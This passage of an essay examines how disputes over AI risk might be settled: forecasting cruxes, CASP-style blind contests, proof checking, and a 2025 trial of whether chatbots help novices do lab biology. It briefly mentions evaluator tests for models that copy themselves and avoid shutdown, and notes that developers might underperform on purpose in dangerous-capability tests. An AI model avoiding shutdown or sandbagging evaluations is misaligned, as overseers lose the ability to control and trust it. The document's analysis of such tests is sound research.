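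The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours taking part, and the concerned group spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. A moderator usually joined the call. Each participant had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind.

By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of this small change came from events outside the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

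Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could list the other's main arguments fairly accurately in a final survey. But a reader of the institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the argument the concerned group put first, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics tended to argue instead that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die.

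The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

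### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions that each person spent about ten minutes on, and gave four questions about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what they would think the risk was if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each participant should think the risk was if the event didn't happen. This was possible because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of their estimates in the two cases, weighted by the probability of each.

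Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it does not, she would have to lower it to 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is 20%.

The value of a crux is how far it would move her on average, on a logarithmic scale. If u is her current estimate and x a possible later one, the size of the move is

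K(x) = x log(x/u) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − u)),

which is zero when x equals u and grows as they separate. With logarithms to base 10, the move to 28% scores 0.0080 and the move to 15.7% scores 0.0027. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives a value of about 0.0045. A perfect oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her on the same scale, so her crux is worth about 2% of an oracle. An event that she thought only 1% likely, but that would take her to 90%, would be worth slightly more, at about 0.0050.

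To settle a dispute, it helps to know whether a crux would also bring two people closer together. The crux that did this best in the study was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the estimates of the pair of opponents for whom this question had its median effect, using the report's names for them.

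| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The organisers combined the two probabilities into one of about 22%. With that figure, a plain average of the last two gaps is 21.7 points. The report's method, which uses a logarithmic scale, gives 21.48 points, and by that measure the best crux would close about 5% of the gap.

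The gap would widen if evaluators found these abilities, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. The question brings them closer only because both think the abilities probably won't appear, in which case Yael would worry a little less.

Even that small gain depends on the two disagreeing about how likely the event is. By Yael's figures, her later estimates average 22.9%, where she started, and Blake's average 0.20%. If they had agreed on the chance, the expected gap could not have shrunk, however strongly each would react. The same holds for any pair and any event. A good crux therefore has to be an event that the two sides predict differently and that both would take seriously. Opponents in a laboratory dispute usually have one, because each side expects the experiment to support it.

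### Why the cruxes did so little

The sceptics thought that any event that would alarm them was very unlikely, because their estimates of the risk were so low. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Most of the questions were also about the years before 2030, although the dispute was about the whole century.

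The groups also learned from different things. These are the medians for four of the questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens, and if not | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens, and if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
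| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40%, 18.9% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

The most valuable question for each group was whether people who already thought like them would change their minds. If the safety researchers changed their minds, the concerned group would become much less worried, but the typical sceptic would ignore it. If the researchers did not, the concerned group would become more worried and the gap between the groups would grow. Each group trusted its own experts, which raises the same problem as choosing judges.

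People who agreed on what would happen could still disagree about what it meant. Most participants thought a finding that models could avoid shutdown would be bad news, but some of the concerned group thought it would be mildly reassuring, because it would show that the tests worked in time. The wording also left room for interpretation. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that one version of the criteria would be far harder for a model to meet than the others.

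The forecasts were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if this happened was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17%, below their starting point, after about an hour. A crux is a poor basis for an agreement if an hour's thought can change whether the event would raise or lower people's estimates.

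The collaboration did meet part of the standard for settling a dispute well, because the sides ended with a clearer account of what still divided them. Much of their disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something this new. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open why people favour one way of reasoning over the other. No result due by 2030 is likely to settle that, but knowing which way of reasoning has led to better predictions would still help.

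### A contest with hidden answers

A forecasting tournament can provide that kind of record, because nobody can look up the future. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, so neither group has earned the right to tell the other to defer. As the questions about 2030 come due, the institute plans to check whether the people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

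Structural biologists have tested predictions against hidden answers since 1994, in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Every two years, laboratories that have worked out new structures, or are about to, hold back the results and give the organisers the sequences. Teams submit predictions by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

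The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and calculate the percentage of amino acids that fall within one, two, four and eight ångströms of the right place (an ångström is about the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 60% are within one ångström, 80% within two, 95% within four and 100% within eight, the score is about 84. The organisers regarded a score of around 90 as comparable to laboratory results.

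In 2018 an early version of AlphaFold, from Google's sister company DeepMind, came first with a median score of just under 60 on the hardest proteins. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins and 87 on the hardest ones, far ahead of every other team.

AlphaFold's result was so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One assessor, the biologist Andrei Lupas, had a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out in ten years, so DeepMind could not have obtained the answer in advance. He had X-ray measurements but could not interpret them. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, his group solved the structure in about half an hour.

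Structural biologists accepted within days of the contest that AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many single proteins about as well as a laboratory could measure them. DeepMind didn't publish its full method or release the code until July 2021. The biologists had little left to object to, because they had supplied the measured structures and spent a quarter of a century settling how to score predictions against them. Google's researchers published their chip paper seven months after the contest, and it is still in dispute.

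DeepMind ran its own system, so nobody could say outsiders had used it badly. The contest also avoided the experimenter's regress, because the biologists had determined the structures by methods that everyone already trusted and did not depend on AlphaFold.

The CASP contest settled only the claim it tested, that AlphaFold could predict a protein's final shape. Some scientists objected to headlines saying that AI had solved protein folding, because AlphaFold doesn't explain how the protein chain folds into that shape. It was also weaker at predicting how several proteins fit together, which later rounds of CASP tested separately.

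### Why risk claims rarely get such a contest

A blind contest needs known answers that no contestant has seen, held by someone who isn't competing. It also needs enough questions to separate skill from luck, and a scoring method that practitioners accept before they know who has won. Some capability claims in biology and security could be tested this way. OpenAI's test on 21 unpublished experiments came close, but the company held the answers itself. An independent body could have held the same results and invited several developers to predict them.

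Software maintainers could do something similar with flaws they have found but not yet announced. The organisers would give each model the whole program and the same budget, then count how many of the known flaws it reported. They would have to trust the contestants with a vulnerable program, and maintainers would need to check any extra reports, since a model might find real flaws that nobody knew about. But such a contest would have tested the claim about Mythos and vulnerability discovery on real software.

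Risk claims usually have no hidden answer to check against, because nobody knows, for example, how many attacks will succeed next year if a company releases a model. Such attacks are rare, and if officials act on a warning, they may never learn whether it was right. Measuring uplift also requires people to use the model, so an organiser cannot just collect predictions and score them.

Teams enter CASP to win, so they can be relied on to get the best from their own systems. But a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon could prefer a low score, since a high one may bring restrictions. If the developer ran its own system, a critic could say that it had not tried. Outside testers would therefore need enough access and time to do the elicitation themselves, though the developer could then say that they had done it badly.

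### Mathematics

In mathematics, checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The checker does not need to know how the author found the proof, how much computing it took or whether the author wanted it to succeed.

Mathematicians and AI companies can still disagree about what a system has done. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists online. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the dispute was over within days.

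The dispute was about the meaning of one word, and Bloom, who had chosen the word, was there to explain it. Anyone who doubted him could look up the papers. His correction did not contradict the smaller claim that GPT-5 was good at finding forgotten results, and mathematicians found that ability useful.

Checking a long proof used to be slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. The proof relied heavily on computer calculation, and after several years the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to write the whole argument in a form a computer could check.

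A proof checker such as Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what the proof has already established. If every step passes, the proof is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers still have to check that the statement it proves is the one they care about. In late 2025 an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem from Bloom's list in Lean, but the wording had left out a condition, so the proof was valid for a much easier problem than the one Erdős and his colleagues had intended.

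In 2026 mathematicians quickly accepted several major AI results, though they checked them in different ways. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of algebraic function can always be reversed. Terence Tao noted in *A Digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify. In principle, a checker only has to confirm that the function is of the right kind and that two different inputs give the same output.

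In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to the company's *Working with Academic Communities to Build Scientific Understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a proof checker, existed the next day. OpenAI published both a week later. With the Lean version, a mathematician who distrusted the company could run the checker and read the formal statement to see whether it matched the conjecture.

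This kind of agreement does not carry over to risk, as the last row of the table of cruxes shows. The forecasters considered whether AI would solve an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, a Millennium Prize problem or the Collatz conjecture by 2030. The concerned group gave such a result a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. Neither group expected it to change their estimate of the risk much, and the concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if it happened.

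Those 2023 guesses about how the forecasters would react may be wrong. During the project itself, several concerned participants became less worried as governments paid more attention to AI, although the group had mostly said that new policies would not affect their views much. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be easy.

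## Running a trial and agreeing on what it showed

A computer can check a proof, but to measure uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves people's performance, researchers have to recruit people, give the system to half of them and compare the two groups' results. They have gone furthest with this in biology, where people who worry about AI tend to cite tests taken at a computer and people who worry less tend to cite a trial done in a laboratory.

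### The scores that caused alarm

The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a person or model must pick all the true ones and none of the false ones to score. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that the best model in the original study got 43.8% of the questions right, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties got 22.1%.

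The model scored twice as high as the experts, but that does not make it twice as good at virology, because all-or-nothing scoring magnifies differences. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 74% of the time will get the whole question right about 22% of the time, while someone who is right 85% of the time will get it about 44% of the time. The experts also worked without AI, had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and could not ask colleagues, as they probably would have in a real laboratory.

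The score caused alarm partly because experts had already estimated how much such a result would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most of those surveyed did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. The institute then checked with SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

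The next question was whether people without training could use the models' knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The 4.16 is a ratio of odds (right answers divided by wrong ones), while accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, and experts scored 22.2%.

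Only ten people did the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet alone, and their backgrounds were in subjects like English and philosophy. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the novices had ample time and the experts had half an hour at most.

A more basic problem is that a model can answer these questions by itself. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. Novices who deferred to the models more also tended to do better. Much of the measured uplift may therefore come from people passing on a model's answer, sometimes after making it worse. People can't simply pass on an answer in a laboratory task, because they have to carry out the model's advice themselves.

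On the one set of tasks where AI didn't help, the organisers had given every participant the key published paper. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. AI may therefore have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right source.

### How the laboratory trial worked

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the bench trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 and describes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques. They worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the materials list included items they did not need.

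The trial had five tasks. The three core ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring genetic material. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models' safety filters were switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

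Several steps that Hong and colleagues took make the result hard to dismiss. They registered the main outcome, completing all three core tasks, before the participants started. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them did not know who had used AI. The team relaxed the success criterion for the virus task after the sessions ended, which would normally raise doubts, but it did so before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

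The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the trial's design. The board also included Kathleen Vogel, who has long argued that tacit knowledge matters in weapons work. Each side of the dispute therefore had some reason to trust the trial before it knew the result.

### What nine successes can show

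Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean that AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 that it doubled the success rate. The 95% interval around 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it was without AI, or more than doubling it. If two more people with AI had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and journalists might have reported a small gain.

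The result looks more informative as a difference in percentage points. On a standard calculation, it is compatible with AI lowering the success rate by up to about 10 points or raising it by up to about 7. A later trial might find a gain of 15 points, the example of a large effect in METR (2026), a set of lessons by one of the 2025 trial's authors. The 2025 trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not give novices a gain that large.

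Whether the absolute or the relative gain matters more depends on the question. If 1,000 novices tried the tasks and AI raised the number who finished from 66 to 132, the success rate would rise by only 6.6 percentage points, but the number of capable people would double. The trial cannot rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate, they would have needed at least 250 people in each group.

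The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Their pilot tests and the experts they consulted had made the tasks look easier than they were. Because so few people finished, the results for individual tasks are more informative about what the models did.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
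| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant when the team counted everyone. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI users' advantage in growing cells was significant, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. The AI users also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the team split the four main laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

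The team then combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished. Still, "a modest benefit" summarizes the results better than "no benefit".

### What forecasters had expected

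While the trial was still producing results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its main outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
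| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well novices would do with AI, the virologists by the most. The virologists' main mistake was overestimating the novices' own ability rather than the AI's help. They predicted that 30% of novices would finish with only the internet and that AI would raise that rate by about a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double the rate.

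Virologists were the most optimistic of the three groups about novices, though they might have been expected to say that nobody learns laboratory work from a screen. Perhaps after years of practice they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. When the researchers resampled the forecasts, the order of the groups held in more than three-quarters of the samples, so that order is likely but not certain. A panel that weighted its members by their record on such questions would probably have relied more on the superforecasters.

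The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. The forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some of this agreement may have come from people moving towards the group.

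Comparing this survey with the earlier one raises a doubt about asking people how they would react to evidence. The earlier specialists had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team on the virology test. AI had done so by the time of the second survey, yet the new group's starting estimate was 0.3%, despite a broader definition of an outbreak. The two groups were mostly different people, and some of the later forecasters may not have heard about the test result. Still, the later group did not treat the score as the earlier group had said they would.

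### Two explanations for the same result

The two explanations for the trial's result imply different kinds of failure. If AI users failed because they lacked hands-on skill, we would expect them to have had the right plan but made mistakes in the lab. If they failed because the models gave them bad advice, we would expect them to have carried out the wrong plan, perhaps quite competently.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tested this in November 2026 by reading the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on DNA assembly because it begins with a decision that people make entirely at a computer. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a method for joining them.

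Sixty AI users requested materials. The original study counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 of those succeeded, so lab work looked like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues noticed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so they checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and another four had used the right pieces with the wrong method.

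| AI users assembling DNA | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a plan that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |
| Failed despite a workable plan | 44 | 17 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked and 17 had a good plan. Both explanations are therefore partly right, but bad plans accounted for more of the failures on this task.

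The 41% success rate in the reanalysis is probably close to the most that better advice could have achieved, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more careful than the rest. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. But the main outcome also required producing the virus, which only 18% of AI users managed, so nobody can say how many more would have completed all three tasks.

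Rodriguez and colleagues also did this work after the trial ended, and they picked a step where they expected models to be useful. Nine days earlier, SecureBio had published an essay arguing that people overrate the tacit knowledge barrier, and Nelly Mak was an author of both pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded only the AI group. People with only the internet may have chosen the wrong pieces just as often, and slightly more of them completed the task. Without the same count for the internet-only group, it is unclear whether the models' advice was worse than a web search or merely no better.

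However, the main finding does not depend on trusting SecureBio. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The notebooks also record which pieces each person used, so another team with access to the notebooks could repeat the count. Researchers in the chip dispute had no shared record of this kind for years.

### What the trial says about tacit knowledge

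Growing human cells depends heavily on practical skill, such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Researchers had assumed that people needed a mentor to learn it, but 55% of the novices managed it with only the internet. AI also seemed to help more with this than with any other core task, while it did not seem to help with assembling DNA, which needed more analysis at a computer. If models already knew everything relevant and novices lacked only manual skill, AI would probably have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

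Part of the confusion is over what "tacit" means. Jia and colleagues distinguish knowledge that someone could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill, and knowledge spread across a team. A chatbot can plausibly supply the first kind. The trial could not show much about team knowledge, because everyone worked alone and the organisers blocked email and messaging.

The trial was also short by the standards of people who think the barrier is low. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to run a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years. The trial's 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. A novice who practiced for a year might do much better, with or without AI.

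In other ways the trial was easier than real life. The participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through every step. The virus was also simpler to make than influenza. Readers could therefore conclude that the trial overstated or understated novices' abilities, depending on which differences they consider more important.

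A third possibility is that the models could have given enough help, but people did not know how to get it. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph of their cells, although the models could have analyzed one. But people who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, which counts against the idea that they only needed to use it more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled badly written questions much worse than those from 2026. If that is right, skill at asking questions matters less now than it did during the trial.

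Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Whether trained people gain more

Someone who has taken a university biology course can ask more precise questions than a complete novice and is more likely to notice a bad answer. Chan and colleagues think such people may gain more from AI than novices do, while experts mostly gain speed and breadth. This matters for risk because people with some training start much closer to being able to do harm.

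The evidence is limited. Chan and colleagues cite a test by OpenAI in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates, answered questions about creating biological threats. GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, which was not statistically significant. The study is old, and its participants did no laboratory work. Junior researchers have successfully edited genes with help from an AI system that planned the experiment, but this was a demonstration, not a randomised trial. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with trained biologists.

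According to METR, trials are difficult to run partly because experts are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Research on dangerous subjects also needs closer oversight.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on this question. It tested whether AI agents could choose the next experiment from the records of real laboratory projects, which is close to the expert judgment that Jia and colleagues consider the hardest skill to learn. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

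A trained biologist may be able to give that sort of hint, but a novice usually can't. This suggests that AI and experience work well together, though there were only 20 tasks and each agent tried them once. The scoring also counted the laboratory's decision as correct, though it may not always have been.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but it helps them less in the laboratory.

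A novice could also avoid the lab work by paying others to do it. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) points out that most of the obstacles in the 2025 trial disappear if AI designs an experiment and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The trial did not test this arrangement, so neither the low success rate nor the dispute over its cause applies directly to novices who outsource the lab work.

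### A checklist for the next trial

The 2025 trial was careful, but people still drew opposite conclusions from it. Most of the later argument was about things the two sides could have settled before the trial started.

| To agree beforehand | What happened in 2025 | What to do next time |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest gain that matters | The organisers planned for a jump from 19% to 40% | Each side names the gain that would change its mind, and the organisers recruit enough people to detect it |
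| How hard the tasks are | Pilot tests and experts overestimated the novices | Run a larger pilot without AI |
| How people use the models | Four hours of general training, and many people never used images | Machine learning researchers choose the models, tools and training |
| What the tasks stand for | Separate tasks, with equipment and materials supplied | Practitioners choose the tasks and say which real obstacles they leave out |
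| Where people fail | Outsiders worked this out later, for one task and one group | Record the plan and the result at every step for everyone, using rules written in advance |
| Who assesses the results | Scientists who did not know who had used AI | Do the same again |
| Reasons to reject the result | Nobody collected these from the two sides | Each side lists the faults that would make it distrust the trial |
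| Access to records | Transcripts and notebooks made a reanalysis possible | Promise both sides the records of every group |

Listing a trial's possible faults before it starts helps avoid the experimenter's regress, in which people judge whether a trial was sound by whether it gave the result they expected. For example, a machine learning researcher who thinks four hours of training is too little should say so before the trial, not after a null result.

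The next trial would also benefit from a third group that gets a correct written procedure and no AI. If these people finished no more often than those with the internet, hands-on skill would be the main obstacle, and better written advice from a model would not help much. If they finished far more often, the obstacle would be information, and better models should help. Organisers could test this safely with the same kind of harmless stand-in tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which would identify the obstacle more precisely.

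The forecasters' second survey is a rough model for the conclusions line of the claim sheet. They estimated the risk of an outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of AI users succeeded at the core tasks, at 0.7% if 25% did while the internet group stayed at 5%, and at 1.3% if half did. The disputants could likewise write down what they would conclude from each possible result. A virologist might write that a 25% success rate would persuade her that models can now replace some of what a mentor teaches. A machine learning researcher might write that a second result near 5%, from a larger trial with current models and proper training, would persuade him that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in the lab.

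They should also agree on which results would not count for either side. Before running another trial the size of the last one, for example, both sides should write down that six successes among AI users and four among the others would not change their minds.

Predicting how a result will change your own views is harder than it seems, as the virology test showed. To check these predictions, the organisers could ask both sides the same questions again a few weeks after the result. Anyone whose views had changed much less than promised would then have to explain why.

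### What a 2025 trial says about the models of late 2026

METR counts four new frontier models released while the trial was running. Participants could use GPT-5 only from 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days.

Newer models do better on the tests that started the argument. One that SecureBio evaluated before its release beat every model the group had previously tried on the virology test. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, and said it held the judgment with some uncertainty.

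Anthropic's statement does not contradict the trial, and the 2025 result does not show that Anthropic is wrong. Anthropic was giving a judgment about a later model and people with some technical background, not counting who finished a task.

The internet group's results should stay relevant longer than the AI group's. Before the trial, people disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed without AI, as the virologists' forecasts show, and the trial measured it. The results for individual tasks also show where novices get stuck. If current models no longer recommend the wrong pieces of DNA, as Rodriguez and colleagues report for several of the old mistakes, a new trial would most likely find a gain in assembling DNA.

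After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of AI users would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find greater uplift. A repeat of the same size would almost certainly detect a rise to 25%, but it could not distinguish 7% from 5%, because that is a difference of one or two people.

METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using benchmarks for the models released in between. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, within the range METR gives for developing leading biology benchmarks, and METR says skilled staff are harder to find than money. The proposal works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once it has published the model for anyone to download.

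A new trial would also need a different comparison group. In 2025 the organisers had to block AI tools, including the summaries in search engines, to create a group that used only the internet. Each year fewer people look things up without AI. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it would add to the models people already have, so some participants should use those models instead.

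## Writing the verdict, and acting before agreement

Most people who use a trial's result will read only a sentence about it, so a good verdict is worded to make misreading difficult. "AI did not help novices in the laboratory" is a fair summary of the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in 2025, but someone could easily apply it to a 2026 model or to trained biologists, or take it to mean that the researchers had ruled out a small gain.

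### What goes into a verdict

The claim sheet already supplies about half of the verdict. The table shows a verdict that a panel might have written on the 2025 trial, with real findings in invented wording.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim and system | The leading chatbots of June to August 2025, with safety filters off, help novices complete three core laboratory tasks |
| Tested | 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, working alone for eight weeks in an equipped laboratory |
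| Not tested | Trained biologists, teams, a year of practice, paying someone else to do the work |
| Finding | A gain of 15 percentage points or more is very unlikely (under 10%). A doubling of the low success rate remains possible |
| Confidence | Medium, because there has been only one trial |
| Minority view | Written and signed by the members who hold it, with the result that would change their minds |
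| Lapses | At the end of 2026, or when leading models stop giving the bad advice that held participants back, whichever is sooner |

Based on the trial's statistics alone, the probability of a 15-point gain is well below 10%. But the panel also has to allow for possible flaws in the trial, such as giving people too little practice with the models. Otherwise it would understate its uncertainty, much as the Lewis review said the reactor study did.

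Dissenters should write their own paragraph of the verdict, because a majority tends to summarise their view as "some experts disagree", which gives a reader nothing to check. In appeal courts, dissenting judges write and sign their own opinions, and later courts sometimes adopt them.

METR published a verdict in November 2026 that gets several of these parts right. Anthropic had reported in August on the risk that its AI would speed up its own AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because METR identified the models by date and judged the risk separately from the threshold, nobody can fairly quote it as simply backing or rejecting the company.

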